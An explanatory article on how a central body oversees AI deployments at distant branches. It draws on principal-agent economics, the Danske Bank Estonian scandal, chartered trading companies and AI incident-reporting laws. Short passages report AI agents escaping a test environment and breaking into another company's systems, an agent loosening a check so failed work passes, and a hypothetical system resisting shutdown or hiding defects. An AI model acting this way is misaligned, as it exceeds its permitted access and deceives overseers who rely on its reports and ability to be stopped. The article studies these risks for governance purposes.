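# Central oversight of AI deployments spread across distant sites and separate organisations

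## What it means to oversee AI deployments from a distance

Central oversight of AI deployments means that one body supervises AI systems that other people run in other places. The body may be a company's head office, the firm that built the model, or a ministry or regulator. Much of the difficulty predates AI, because head offices have depended on distant managers for centuries, but some of it is new because the central body must now supervise a machine as well as a manager.

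An imaginary insurer has forty local offices in a dozen countries. Each office uses the same AI model to read home-insurance claims and recommend payment or refusal. Head office chose the model, wrote the rules for its use, and answers to customers and regulators when something goes wrong. One rule is that a member of staff must read the file before any refusal goes out. The Lisbon office has connected the model to a list of Portuguese repair prices and added some instructions of its own. The Leeds office has done the same, with different prices and instructions.

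Head office is the *centre*, the body that sets the rules for many deployments and answers for them. Lisbon and Leeds are *branches*. A branch is any local office, subsidiary, partner, customer or agency that runs a system day to day. A *deployment* is an AI system in use at a particular place, for a particular purpose, under particular people. The insurer therefore has one model and forty deployments. Head office can test the model thoroughly and still not know about the instruction that someone in Lisbon added last Tuesday.

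### Kinds of distance and kinds of centre

The most obvious kind of distance is geographic. It matters less than it did when reports travelled by ship, because records from Lisbon reach head office within seconds, but it still limits what a reviewer knows. A reviewer who opens the Lisbon file sees what the staff typed in, not the flooded kitchen, and may not know that local builders doubled their prices in the spring.

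Organisational distance arises when a partner or customer runs the system. If the insurer licenses its claims tool to an independent broker, the people using it work for another employer, and head office has only the rights the contract gives it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the extreme case. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that the developer of an open-weight chatbot will generally have no oversight once others deploy it, and that further training can bypass the controls the developer built in.

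Technical distance is the gap between what a system does and what the centre can understand of how it works. Head office might hold a complete log of every claim and still be unable to tell why the model refused one. Better tools may not close this gap. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even a supervisor who could observe an AI agent's internal states could not reliably infer the agent's intent from them. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review can catch a reviewer's slip but cannot make up for a lack of the understanding needed to recognise a given kind of failure.

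How much these distances weaken oversight depends on who the centre is. A company overseeing its subsidiaries usually has the most control, since it can read their files, change their settings and dismiss their managers. A *developer*, which builds a model, is further removed from its *deployers*, which put the model to use. It can alter the model, or cut off a customer who reaches it through the developer's own servers, but it often knows little about the workplace where the answers are used. A government body overseeing agencies or private firms has the force of law but usually sees the least of their daily practice. Governments have been in that position before. *The Agency Problem of Empire* examines how the British Colonial Office tried to restrain governors who were far away and whom messages took a long time to reach.

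These arrangements stack, so a body that answers to one centre can itself be the centre for others. In 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The government could command Anthropic, and Anthropic could switch off the models, but a centre that cannot distinguish between its users has to treat them all the same way.

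Oversight is also harder when there are many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number presumably depends on the stakes, since a missed error in a refused claim does more harm than one in a meeting summary.

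### Two agents at every branch

Economists use the term *principal-agent problem* for the general difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act for you (the principal) when they know more than you do and want different things. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory to AI, along with the common law of agency, the body of law on people who act for others.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes several problems that arise when an agent knows more than its principal. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does, which economists call moral hazard. It may be unable to judge beforehand what sort of agent it is taking on (adverse selection). Or both sides may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court or regulator. LaCroix adds that, between people, a conflict of interest is neither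 necessary nor sufficient for the problem to arise. A loyal Lisbon manager who has misunderstood the rules can do as much damage as a disloyal one if head office cannot see what is happening.

In 1976 the economists Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of this kind of delegation into three parts, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their breakdown to AI. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends something on binding itself, which they called bonding. The third part, the residual loss, is the value the principal still loses because the agent decides differently than the principal would. For the insurer, monitoring means auditors and their air fares, bonding might be a cap on what Lisbon can pay out on its own, and the residual loss is the claims Lisbon still gets wrong. If head office lets the system settle more claims without review, its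 monitoring bill falls and its residual loss rises.

At the Lisbon office there are two agents, the local staff and the AI system, and the first instructs the second. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, analyse a chain of this shape, in which a wealth manager is the client's agent and at the same time the AI system's principal. They divide the damage according to where it arose. Let F score a decision by the authorised mandate with all the facts known. Let a₀ be the best choice on that score, a₁ the choice that follows from what the client disclosed, a₂ the choice that follows from the instructions the manager wrote, and a₃ the recommendation the system issued. Then:

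F(a₀) − F(a₃) = [F(a₀) − F(a₁)] + [F(a₁) − F(a₂)] + [F(a₂) − F(a₃)]

The three brackets are the losses from disclosure, translation and execution. The equation only itemises these losses, and a gain in one bracket can hide a loss in another, but a supervisor can use it to decide where to look. If head office takes the client's place and the Lisbon staff take the manager's, the brackets cover what head office told the staff, how the staff interpreted it, and whether the system followed the staff's instructions. Testing the system against its own instructions measures only the third loss.

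Kurz and colleagues tested faults of the first two kinds in a simulation of eight decisions, built from four constructed client mandates. Leaving out the client's liabilities led to two choices that broke liquidity limits, and leaving out the manager's terms led to two that broke capacity limits. A wrongly transmitted weighting between client and manager changed four more. Each time, the system correctly optimised what it had received. Constructed cases cannot show how common such faults are in real offices, but they do show that a bad outcome at a branch does not prove the model is bad.

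Actual events can be harder to divide up. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben writes that no person directed each step, but that people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed.

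Staff and AI agents also respond to different pressures. Staff have wages, careers and reputations to protect. DeBardeleben gives the example of a failed physics simulation that someone could "rescue" by loosening a numerical check. A scientist who does that knows it may harm them later. An AI agent may take the same shortcut, and engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but it had no career at stake when it acted. DeBardeleben calls this the accountability asymmetry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses economics to reach a similar conclusion, that incentive pay does not influence an AI agent, which leaves human review and built-in limits as the means of control.

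*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues otherwise. It holds that because developers train these systems to maximise an objective, the economist's model of a self-interested agent may fit them better than it fits people, and well-designed incentives can therefore steer them. The disagreement matters less at a branch than it seems to. A developer can use rewards to shape a model during training, but a manager in Lisbon has no reward to offer it. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might come to care about consequences but doubts that this would be an improvement, since a system with a stake in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

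For now, the centre has to oversee the AI system through limits and review, and influence the people around it through their interests. Holding the organisation liable for whatever its system does addresses only the people. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, provided the liability leads the organisation to put controls in place before the system acts. Otherwise, liability mostly takes effect after the damage is done.

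### Control, oversight and the loop that joins them

Manheim and Homewood distinguish *control* from *oversight*, two words that people often use interchangeably. Control is the operational power to change or stop what a system does, before or during use. Oversight works after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, by reviewing what happened and prompting remedies or better incentives. They count red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as oversight even when it takes place before launch. Oversight makes it possible to hold a particular person to account, but does not guarantee it.

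For the insurer, a software block on any refusal that no employee has opened is control, while a monthly review of Lisbon's refusals is oversight. A head office may well have oversight without control, in which case it can read reports about an instruction but cannot remove it. Including a person in the process does not amount to control either. If Lisbon's staff open each file and click "approve" without reading it, the process appears to include human review, but none takes place.

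A loop with five steps connects oversight to control: something happens at the branch, someone reports or finds it, someone judges it, an order goes out, and the order takes effect. Suppose that on 1 March the Lisbon manager, facing a backlog, tells the system to refuse every claim that comes without photographs. On 5 April an analyst at head office notices the jump in refusals in Lisbon's monthly figures. A committee decides on 19 April that the instruction breaks company rules, and the order to remove it goes out the next day. Lisbon removes the instruction on 29 April.

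The *oversight delay*, the time from the start of the problem until the centre's remedy takes effect at the branch, is 59 days. Sending the order took only a few seconds of that. The delay is arguably longer, because the people whose claims the system refused in March are still out of pocket until someone reopens those claims. *Escalation* means passing a decision or a warning from the branch up to the centre. If a Lisbon clerk had escalated the matter in the first week, the delay would have been shorter.

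If any step in the loop fails, the problem remains, but Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the condition for everything else. When nothing better is available, they suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of supervision. Suppose head office reviews 36 of the 40 offices (0.9), catches half the failures there (0.5) and fixes four in five of those it catches (0.8). None of these figures looks alarming alone, but their product is 0.36, which means that little more than a third of all failures would be fixed.

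Response time also limits central oversight. A slow response can still correct reversible harm, as when a bank discovers a fraud in time to cancel the transfer. But when harm is permanent and happens before the centre can respond, the centre has to rely on limits it built into the deployment beforehand, or on someone at the branch with the power to stop it.

### The chartered companies

The usual historical comparison is with the *chartered companies*, trading companies that held overseas rights from a state and took direction from a distant head office. The East India Company, founded by London merchants in 1600, began by trading spices, came to rule much of India, and was a shell by the time it closed in 1874. The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, bought furs at posts thousands of miles from London. The University of Oxford's *The Hudson's Bay Company* (2019) explains that this was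 too far away for the partners to oversee the transactions themselves. The company's governor and committee set policy in London from the annual reports, post journals and account books supplied by officials on the bay, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hudson's Bay Company*. *Giants of an Earlier Capitalism* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1988) classes such companies with modern multinationals, as managerial hierarchies with systems for controlling managers over space and time.

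How well that control worked is disputed. Earlier historians argued that slow communication left the companies unable to restrain their managers, some of whom traded privately. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, replied that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem and worked to contain it through employment contracts, control systems and the social life of its posts. *The Invisible Charter* likens AI laboratories to the East India Company because of the power the laboratories may gain over countries that depend on their systems. For supervision, the more useful parallel is the Hudson's Bay Company's London committee, which read the previous year's journals and decided what the posts should do next.

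## Reports from the branch and how late they arrive

Lisbon's faulty instruction stayed in force for 59 days, the sum of four delays. Detection (D) lasts from the start of a problem until someone able to report it notices. Transmission (T) lasts from then until the news reaches the people who can decide what to do. Judgement (J) is the time they take to decide, and enforcement (E) is the time until their decision takes effect at the branch. In Lisbon, D was 35 days, J was 14 and E was 10. T was close to zero because the analyst who noticed the refusals worked at head office.

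When one fault strikes several branches, a simple formula gives the approximate harm:

harm = n × r × (D + T + J + E)

Here n is the number of branches affected, r is the number of harmful acts per branch per hour, and the delays are in hours. Suppose the insurer's head office sends all forty branches an update that makes the model misread one kind of policy, and each branch then makes two wrong decisions an hour, day and night. Staff notice after 72 hours. Their report takes 24 hours to reach the right committee, which decides in 12, and the correction takes another 4. The total delay is 112 hours, so the branches make 40 × 2 × 112 = 8,960 wrong decisions.

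Instant transmission would cut the total to 7,040. Halving the detection time without speeding up the report would cut it to 6,080. An hour saved at any stage prevents the same 80 wrong decisions, so the centre should look for the stage where it can remove the most hours with the least effort. A faster reporting system can save at most T.

The formula is crude because it treats every wrong decision as equally bad and assumes that all forty branches go wrong and recover together. If they do not, the centre can calculate each branch's total separately and add the totals. Having many branches can also speed up detection. If the branches notice faults independently, and each has the same chance of noticing in any given hour, the first of forty will notice, on average, in one-fortieth of the time a single branch would take. The centre benefits only if that first branch reports the fault and someone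 realises that it is not local.

AI agents make detection more urgent because they keep acting between inspections. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise such systems. It recounts a trial in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly by repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better at Anthropic's own offices. A centre that watched only that site would have learned little about how the same system performed at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

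### Letters, ships and the telegraph

Sailing ships lengthened both transmission and enforcement, because they carried the reports as well as the orders sent in reply. A letter from London to India, round the Cape of Good Hope, commonly took about half a year, so an official in Calcutta who asked for instructions might wait a year or more for them. In Hudson Bay, ice limited the company's ships to summer, and London's answer to one summer's letters generally arrived with the next summer's ships. Even if the committee had decided everything on the day it read the post, T and E together would have totalled about a year.

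*Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* argues that the Hudson's Bay Company tried to restrain its distant managers despite such delays. A head office that cannot shorten the wait can still reduce the formula's r, the rate at which things go wrong, by choosing and binding its managers carefully before they sail. It will still find out late if a carefully chosen manager turns out badly.

By the 1870s submarine cables linked Britain with India, and a message could arrive within hours. According to *'The telegraph and the bank'* (2015), entrepreneurs built the network to support existing trade until the 1890s, when states and companies began laying cables to open new markets and for military reasons. The resulting network left lasting inequalities in who had information. A manager in a busy port could wire London the same day, while one at a remote inland post might still need a messenger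 to reach the telegraph office.

The cable companies also charged by the word, which encouraged people to send less. A merchant could report the price of cotton cheaply but would hesitate to wire a full account of a suspicious set of books. The telegraph cut T and the part of E that an order spent at sea. It did little to shorten D, because someone at the branch still had to notice the problem and decide to report it. It also gave the directors in London no better way to judge a brief message from a place they had never seen.

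### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest financial institution in Denmark, could reach its Estonian branch by email, telephone or a short flight from Copenhagen, yet more than eight years passed between a specific warning to head office and the closure of the business it concerned. The fullest account is Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned. The law firm already advised the bank on other matters and does not present its investigation as impartial or fully independent. Its finding that the board, its chairman and the chief executive breached no legal duty to the bank therefore deserves some caution, but the dated letters and minutes it quotes are firmer evidence.

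In February 2007 Danske Bank took over Finland's Sampo Bank and, with it, an Estonian bank that served several thousand customers from outside Estonia. On 8 June the Russian central bank wrote to the Danish financial regulator that these customers were taking part in transactions of doubtful origin worth billions of roubles a month, which might include money laundering. The regulator forwarded the letter to Danske Bank's executive board on 18 June, ten days after the Russian central bank wrote it.

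On 27 August head office assured the regulator that Estonian inspectors had found the bank compliant. The English summary of their inspection, which criticised how the bank dealt with its foreign customers in practice, reached Copenhagen on 20 September, five weeks after the inspectors had issued the report in Estonian. The following year the bank dropped a plan to move its Baltic business onto the group's IT platform because it considered the move too expensive, so the group's monitoring systems did not cover the branch. Many of the branch's files were also in Estonian or Russian.

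Danske Bank's head office kept receiving information about its Estonian branch and mostly misjudged it. In March 2010 the executive board discussed the branch's 30 per cent share of the suspicious activity reports that banks in Estonia filed with the authorities. Someone attributed this to Danske Bank having higher standards than its competitors. After a visit in May 2012, compliance staff noted in an appendix that the branch did not screen incoming payments. The executive board, the audit committee and the board of directors received similar statements in reports for 2013.

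Some reports were favourable. Estonian inspectors wrote in 2009 that staff attitudes had improved considerably, and in November 2012 internal auditors gave the branch's anti-money-laundering work their best rating. A director who read all the reports as they arrived had some reason to feel reassured. The Danish regulator also received warnings. According to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, the Estonian regulator informed it of inspection findings in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014.

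In mid-2013 a bank that cleared the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship over money-laundering concerns, and head office began a review. At a meeting in October the chief executive called for a "middle ground" and asked to discuss the matter further elsewhere. Bruun & Hjejle found no record of any follow-up.

On 27 December 2013 an employee at the branch emailed a member of the executive board and staff in three head-office departments, alleging that the branch was knowingly dealing with a company that had filed false accounts. Head office sent auditors from outside the branch. On 5 February 2014 they reported that they could not identify the source of customers' funds or the real owners, and recommended an independent review of all non-resident customers. The chief executive replied that the bank should consider stopping new business and winding down the rest. A working group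 met two days later.

The auditors had findings 40 days after the email, but closing the business took another 22 months. On 14 February the working group heard that the branch had shut down its business with intermediaries, customers that moved money for unknown clients of their own, but some of them kept making payments. The customer review lasted until January 2015, and the branch's own relationship managers wrote the memos for it. In June 2014 the chief executive told the board that it would be unwise to speed up an exit from the Baltic countries, because haste might lower the sale price. In the first half of 2015 the branch was still planning to keep most of its non-resident customers. It began a proper run-off only after the last banks clearing its dollar payments had withdrawn and the Estonian regulator had stepped in.

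Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because closing thousands of accounts takes time. But the branch could do most of the work in five months once it had to. It still had 2,169 of these customers at the end of July 2015, and it shut the division that served them on 23 December.

About €200 billion passed through the accounts under investigation at Danske Bank's Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015. Bruun & Hjejle, the law firm that investigated, expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but could not say accurately how much. When Danske Bank published the investigation, it conceded that its earlier measures had been too little and too late. The Estonian regulator, Finantsinspektsioon, has said that the actual extent of the violations became apparent only in autumn 2018. The bank had closed that business almost three years earlier. It can therefore take years after the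 first alarm to learn the size of a problem, and an early remedy may be based on a serious underestimate.

### What disappears on the way up

Directors cannot read everything that forty branches write, so someone has to condense it. Bruun & Hjejle traced what happened to five important sources of information as they moved up through Danske Bank in 2014. The Estonian regulator's draft inspection report from that September is a particularly clear case.

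The inspectors had found that the branch systematically took on customers who showed the simplest and most common signs of suspicious activity, and that its system for monitoring people and transactions was effectively not working. A compliance employee in Copenhagen read the summary and called it "brutal to say the least", close to the worst they had ever seen in the field. The executive board never received the draft report. In October it heard that the regulator was "very critical" and that there was "no cause for panic". The audit committee, a smaller group of directors, read of "rather harsh language". The full board of directors received no information at its October meeting. In January 2015 it read that the final report "contained critical observations", largely in line with what the bank's own auditors had found the previous March.

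Most of those phrases were true. But "harsh language" describes only the inspectors' tone, and a director could not have learned from it that they had found the monitoring did not work. The summaries also made a current problem look like an old one. Head office stressed that the inspectors had considered the facts only up to 31 December 2013 and not the work done since. That was fair, but most of the customers were still at the branch.

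Doubt can disappear in much the same way. In May 2014 the legal department passed on what it called the full list of the whistleblower's allegations, but the list omitted the claim that staff were colluding with customers. Compliance staff then went through 14 allegations. Five had proved true, two were still under examination, and seven remained unverified or only partly verified. In July the responsible business unit suggested saying that the allegations "have all been investigated". Internal audit adopted this wording in October, and the executive board and the audit committee received that version.

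The branch did some of the editing before its reports went out. A draft memo of October 2013 warned that the intermediaries' clients could use a certain bond arrangement for money laundering. A member of the branch's management had that warning removed. The final version said only that the branch did not fully know who those clients were. A reader could still have inferred the danger, but was less likely to.

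Condensing does not always have this effect. In 2014 an outside consultancy told head office that the branch had fewer minor problems than some of its peers but greater critical gaps. Compliance staff passed this comparison to the audit committee almost word for word, but added that the branch had begun to deal with the findings. The board of directors saw neither the consultancy's report nor the comparison. Danske Bank later said it would include whistleblower reports and correspondence with regulators in its reporting to the board. This preserves the original wording but makes the papers longer, and directors may not finish them.

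In an AI deployment, the centre may hold complete logs and so be able to recover the detail, but someone still has to decide which logs to open, usually based on a summary. If an AI model writes that summary, the centre can test the model by planting a serious finding in the source material and checking whether the finding is still recognisable in the summary the centre receives.

### Legal deadlines for AI incidents

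Laws on AI incidents mostly limit T by setting a deadline for a company to tell the authorities after it learns of an incident. The three best-known laws differ in whom they bind and how long they allow.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (as adopted in 2024) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to the national market surveillance authority, or to the EU's AI Office for systems it supervises | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Start date has passed, but the main rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply |
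| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office within the Department of Financial Services | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

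The EU defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or sells it under their own name. The current text of the AI Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

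The act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the full high-risk regime no longer starts on that date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those rules apply. In November 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on how providers should report. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, in a chapter that has applied since August 2025, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

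July's amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the AI Office alone now supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It will receive the serious incident reports for these systems.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the result as aligning the act with California's law. The deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE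 Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that a developer that fails to report in New York faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The difference in deadlines may not last, because, as Davis Polk points out, New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports.

None of the three laws would clearly require the insurer to report its 8,960 wrong decisions, so head office would have to write its own rule. The American laws cover developers of frontier models, and the insurer is a deployer. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home-insurance claims.

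All three clocks start only when someone knows about the incident, and New York's may start later still. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the 72 hours as running from the moment a developer has determined that a critical safety incident has occurred, which can be well after the first suspicion. The Danske Bank case shows how a threshold like this can hold back a report. On 10 February 2014, five days after the auditors had reported that they could not identify the owners of customers' money, compliance staff told the working group that there was no need to inform the regulator because they did not yet suspect money laundering.

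A long detection time makes even a strict deadline less useful. If a fault goes unnoticed for 90 days, a developer that takes the full time allowed will report on day 93 under New York's limit and on day 105 under California's. New York's deadline is one-fifth as long, but it shortens the total wait by only about 11 per cent. A company that doesn't look for incidents will never miss a deadline, so a reporting rule also needs a monitoring rule. The AI Act has such a rule, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience of their systems in use. With automated monitoring, it is also unclear whether a company "knows" about an alert that no employee has opened.

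After a report arrives, the authorities have their own time limits for assessing it and enforcing the rules. A national authority that suspects an infringement involving a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to assess it. The Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will use its powers. At the earlier example's rate of 80 wrong decisions an hour, a system would make more than 230,000 in four months if nobody else intervened. For systems under national supervision, an authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that AI agents complicate the division of authority between national bodies and the AI Office and could delay intervention.

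The law can also speed up detection by letting more people report. New York's office must accept reports from the public as well as developers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a report must contain: the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a national authority, and EU whistleblower protection covers people who report one. Danske Bank's most useful warnings came by similar routes, from a foreign central bank, a bank that cleared its dollar payments, and an employee who wrote directly to head office. The branch's own reports on money laundering in 2008 had been mostly green, the best of three ratings.

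## Conflicts of interest in local operations

The staff who reported on money laundering at Danske Bank's Estonian branch worked for the business that earned money from the suspect customers. Such an arrangement can go wrong even if nobody is dishonest. People whose pay, promotion or friendships depend on an AI deployment have reasons to judge it leniently, and a few will have reasons to break the rules outright.

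### When breaking a rule pays

Economists usually model deliberate rule-breaking as a bet. A branch manager gains by breaking a rule when

b > p × (F + V)

Here b is what the manager gains locally, p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and V is the value of keeping the job. The right-hand side is the manager's expected loss. This simple version assumes that a manager who is caught always loses the job but keeps b.

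Suppose the Lisbon manager will earn a bonus of 100 for clearing the backlog, and can clear it by telling the system to refuse every claim that lacks photographs. If head office catches one such breach in ten, F + V must exceed 1,000 for the manager to expect a loss from the breach. If it catches half of them, the threshold falls to 200. If 100 is about two weeks' pay, these thresholds are about twenty weeks' pay and four weeks' pay. Losing a decent job probably costs most people four weeks' pay, but it is less certain to cost them twenty.

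The probability p is the chance that the centre notices a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. A head office that notices half of all breaches and punishes a fifth of those has a p of 0.1, the same as one that notices a tenth and punishes them all. Danske Bank's head office had received many warnings by 2013, so better detection alone might not have raised p by much.

Slow detection also raises b, because the manager keeps gaining from a forbidden instruction for as long as it stays in force. If the Lisbon bonus is monthly and auditors visit once a year, the manager can collect 1,200 before they arrive. If the auditors have an even chance of spotting the breach, F + V would then have to exceed 2,400.

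Head office often has more control over the bonus, b, than over any other term in the formula, because it wrote the bonus scheme. At p = 0.1, cutting the bonus from 100 to 20 lowers the required F + V to 200, as would keeping the bonus at 100 and raising p to 0.5. Cutting the bonus requires no extra auditors, but it may leave the backlog uncleared.

V is harder to judge from a distance. It is how much more this post is worth to the manager than their next-best job, added up over the years they expected to stay. A manager who is about to retire, or who has an offer from a competitor, has little to lose however good the salary is.

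The condition describes a manager who weighs the gains and risks of breaking a rule. It does not cover a loyal manager who has misread the rule, and it fits poorly with people who break rules out of loyalty to someone else, since their gain isn't money. It also leaves out the AI system, to which wages and dismissal may not apply. But the system changes the manager's risks. A manager who wanted thousands of improper refusals once needed clerks to write them, and any of the clerks might have told someone. Now a single line of instructions to the system is enough, although head office may be able to find that line in a log.

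### Private trade in the East India Company

The East India Company's staff, known as servants, traded for the company and on their own account at the same time. The company generally kept the route between Asia and Britain for itself and let them trade between Asian ports. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that dismissal and private trade were what made the servants' contracts work, even though private trade, which they carried on with the help of company resources, seems to invite cheating. Salaries and the bonds recruits gave before they started, promising to forfeit money if they misbehaved, served little purpose.

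The incentive condition suggests why. An imaginary servant expects to stay five more years on a salary of 10 a year, and makes another 200 a year from trade that he could not do without the post. Dismissal would cost him 1,050, compared with 50 if he had only the salary. If the company catches one fraud in ten, the salary alone deters any fraud worth less than 5, while the salary and the trade together deter any worth less than 105. A bond of 100 would raise either threshold by just 10. Permission to trade also reduced b, because a servant gained nothing by hiding a cargo that the company allowed.

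This had other disadvantages for the company. A servant who also ran his own business had less time for the company's, and put some of the company's resources into his own. Hejeebu calls this a multi-task problem, in which an agent divides his effort between jobs and the principal benefits from only some of them.

Private trade could restrain a servant only while steady profits were worth more to him than one big theft. After the company's victory at Plassey in 1757, its servants in Bengal gained access to tax revenue and to presents from Indian rulers, and some made a fortune within a few years. This raised b, and it also lowered V because someone who is already rich has little reason to keep the post.

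In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith blamed the conduct of the East India Company's servants on the situation in which the company had placed them, not on their characters. He thought their loudest critics would probably have behaved no better. He considered it foolish to expect clerks ten thousand miles away to stop trading for themselves just because their masters told them to. He also observed that they wanted to leave India as soon as they could, and that once they had gone home with their money, what happened to the country made no difference to them.

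Adam Smith had a lower opinion of private trade than Hejeebu's findings might suggest, but he was considering the people of Bengal as well as the company's contracts. The company's servants harmed them by trying to monopolise the goods the servants traded. An arrangement can align a branch's interests with its head office's while harming everyone the branch deals with. If the insurer gave its Lisbon office a share of every saving on claims, both offices would want to keep payments low, and policyholders would receive less.

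The finding about salaries probably depends on how small they were. From the late 1780s the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, paid revenue officials in Bengal far more and forbade them to trade. Higher pay is another way to give officials a reason to keep their posts.

### Control at Hudson's Bay and in the Dutch fleet

The Hudson's Bay Company treated private fur trading by its employees as an offence. *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* disputes the view of historians who argued, in effect, that the company's chance of detecting such trading was too low to enforce the rule.

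Carlos and Nicholas (1993), in *Managing the Manager*, examined the dispute quantitatively with a principal-agent model of the company. They calibrated the model by setting its unknown quantities so that its results matched the historical record. Their estimates indicated that self-interested managers were a potential problem for chartered companies, but that this company had its managers under control.

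The data are the weak point because they come from the company's own records. Managers at the posts supplied much of what London knew, and a manager who hid his trading well from the committee presumably hid it from later economists too. Geography may also have made the company's task easier than the East India Company's. Furs bound for London left the bay on a few company ships each summer, so there were few places to search, whereas a servant in India could sell his goods in a port where London had nobody.

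*Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) uses the personnel records of more than half a million seafarers who worked for the Dutch East India Company between 1700 and 1796 to examine what kept them from deserting. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company treated private trade as a market activity subordinate to the chain of command. When the company put private trade above the chain of command, social bonds did more to prevent desertion, possibly because officers with their own cargoes to look after make poor monitors.

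Desertion is easier to measure than fraud, because a captain can count the crew but may never find out about a false entry in the accounts. So the Dutch records are better evidence about preventing desertion than about preventing fraud. Even so, the result should worry a head office that pays its branches to put local revenue first and then relies on audits to keep them in order.

### Microsoft and its Israeli subsidiary

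In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft investigated how the Israeli military was using its cloud and AI services and then, according to press reports, how its own Israeli office had behaved. The centre in this case was Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle. The two branches were Israel's Ministry of Defense, a customer whose Unit 8200 gathers signals intelligence, and Microsoft Israel, the local sales and marketing office.

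In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that its first investigation had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other providers supported.

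On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's version, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reports that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. At a meeting in late 2021, the unit's commander had won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate, customised area within Azure. By early 2022 engineers from Microsoft and the unit were in daily contact, and some of the Microsoft engineers had served in Unit 8200.

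The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told them that the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several argued that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

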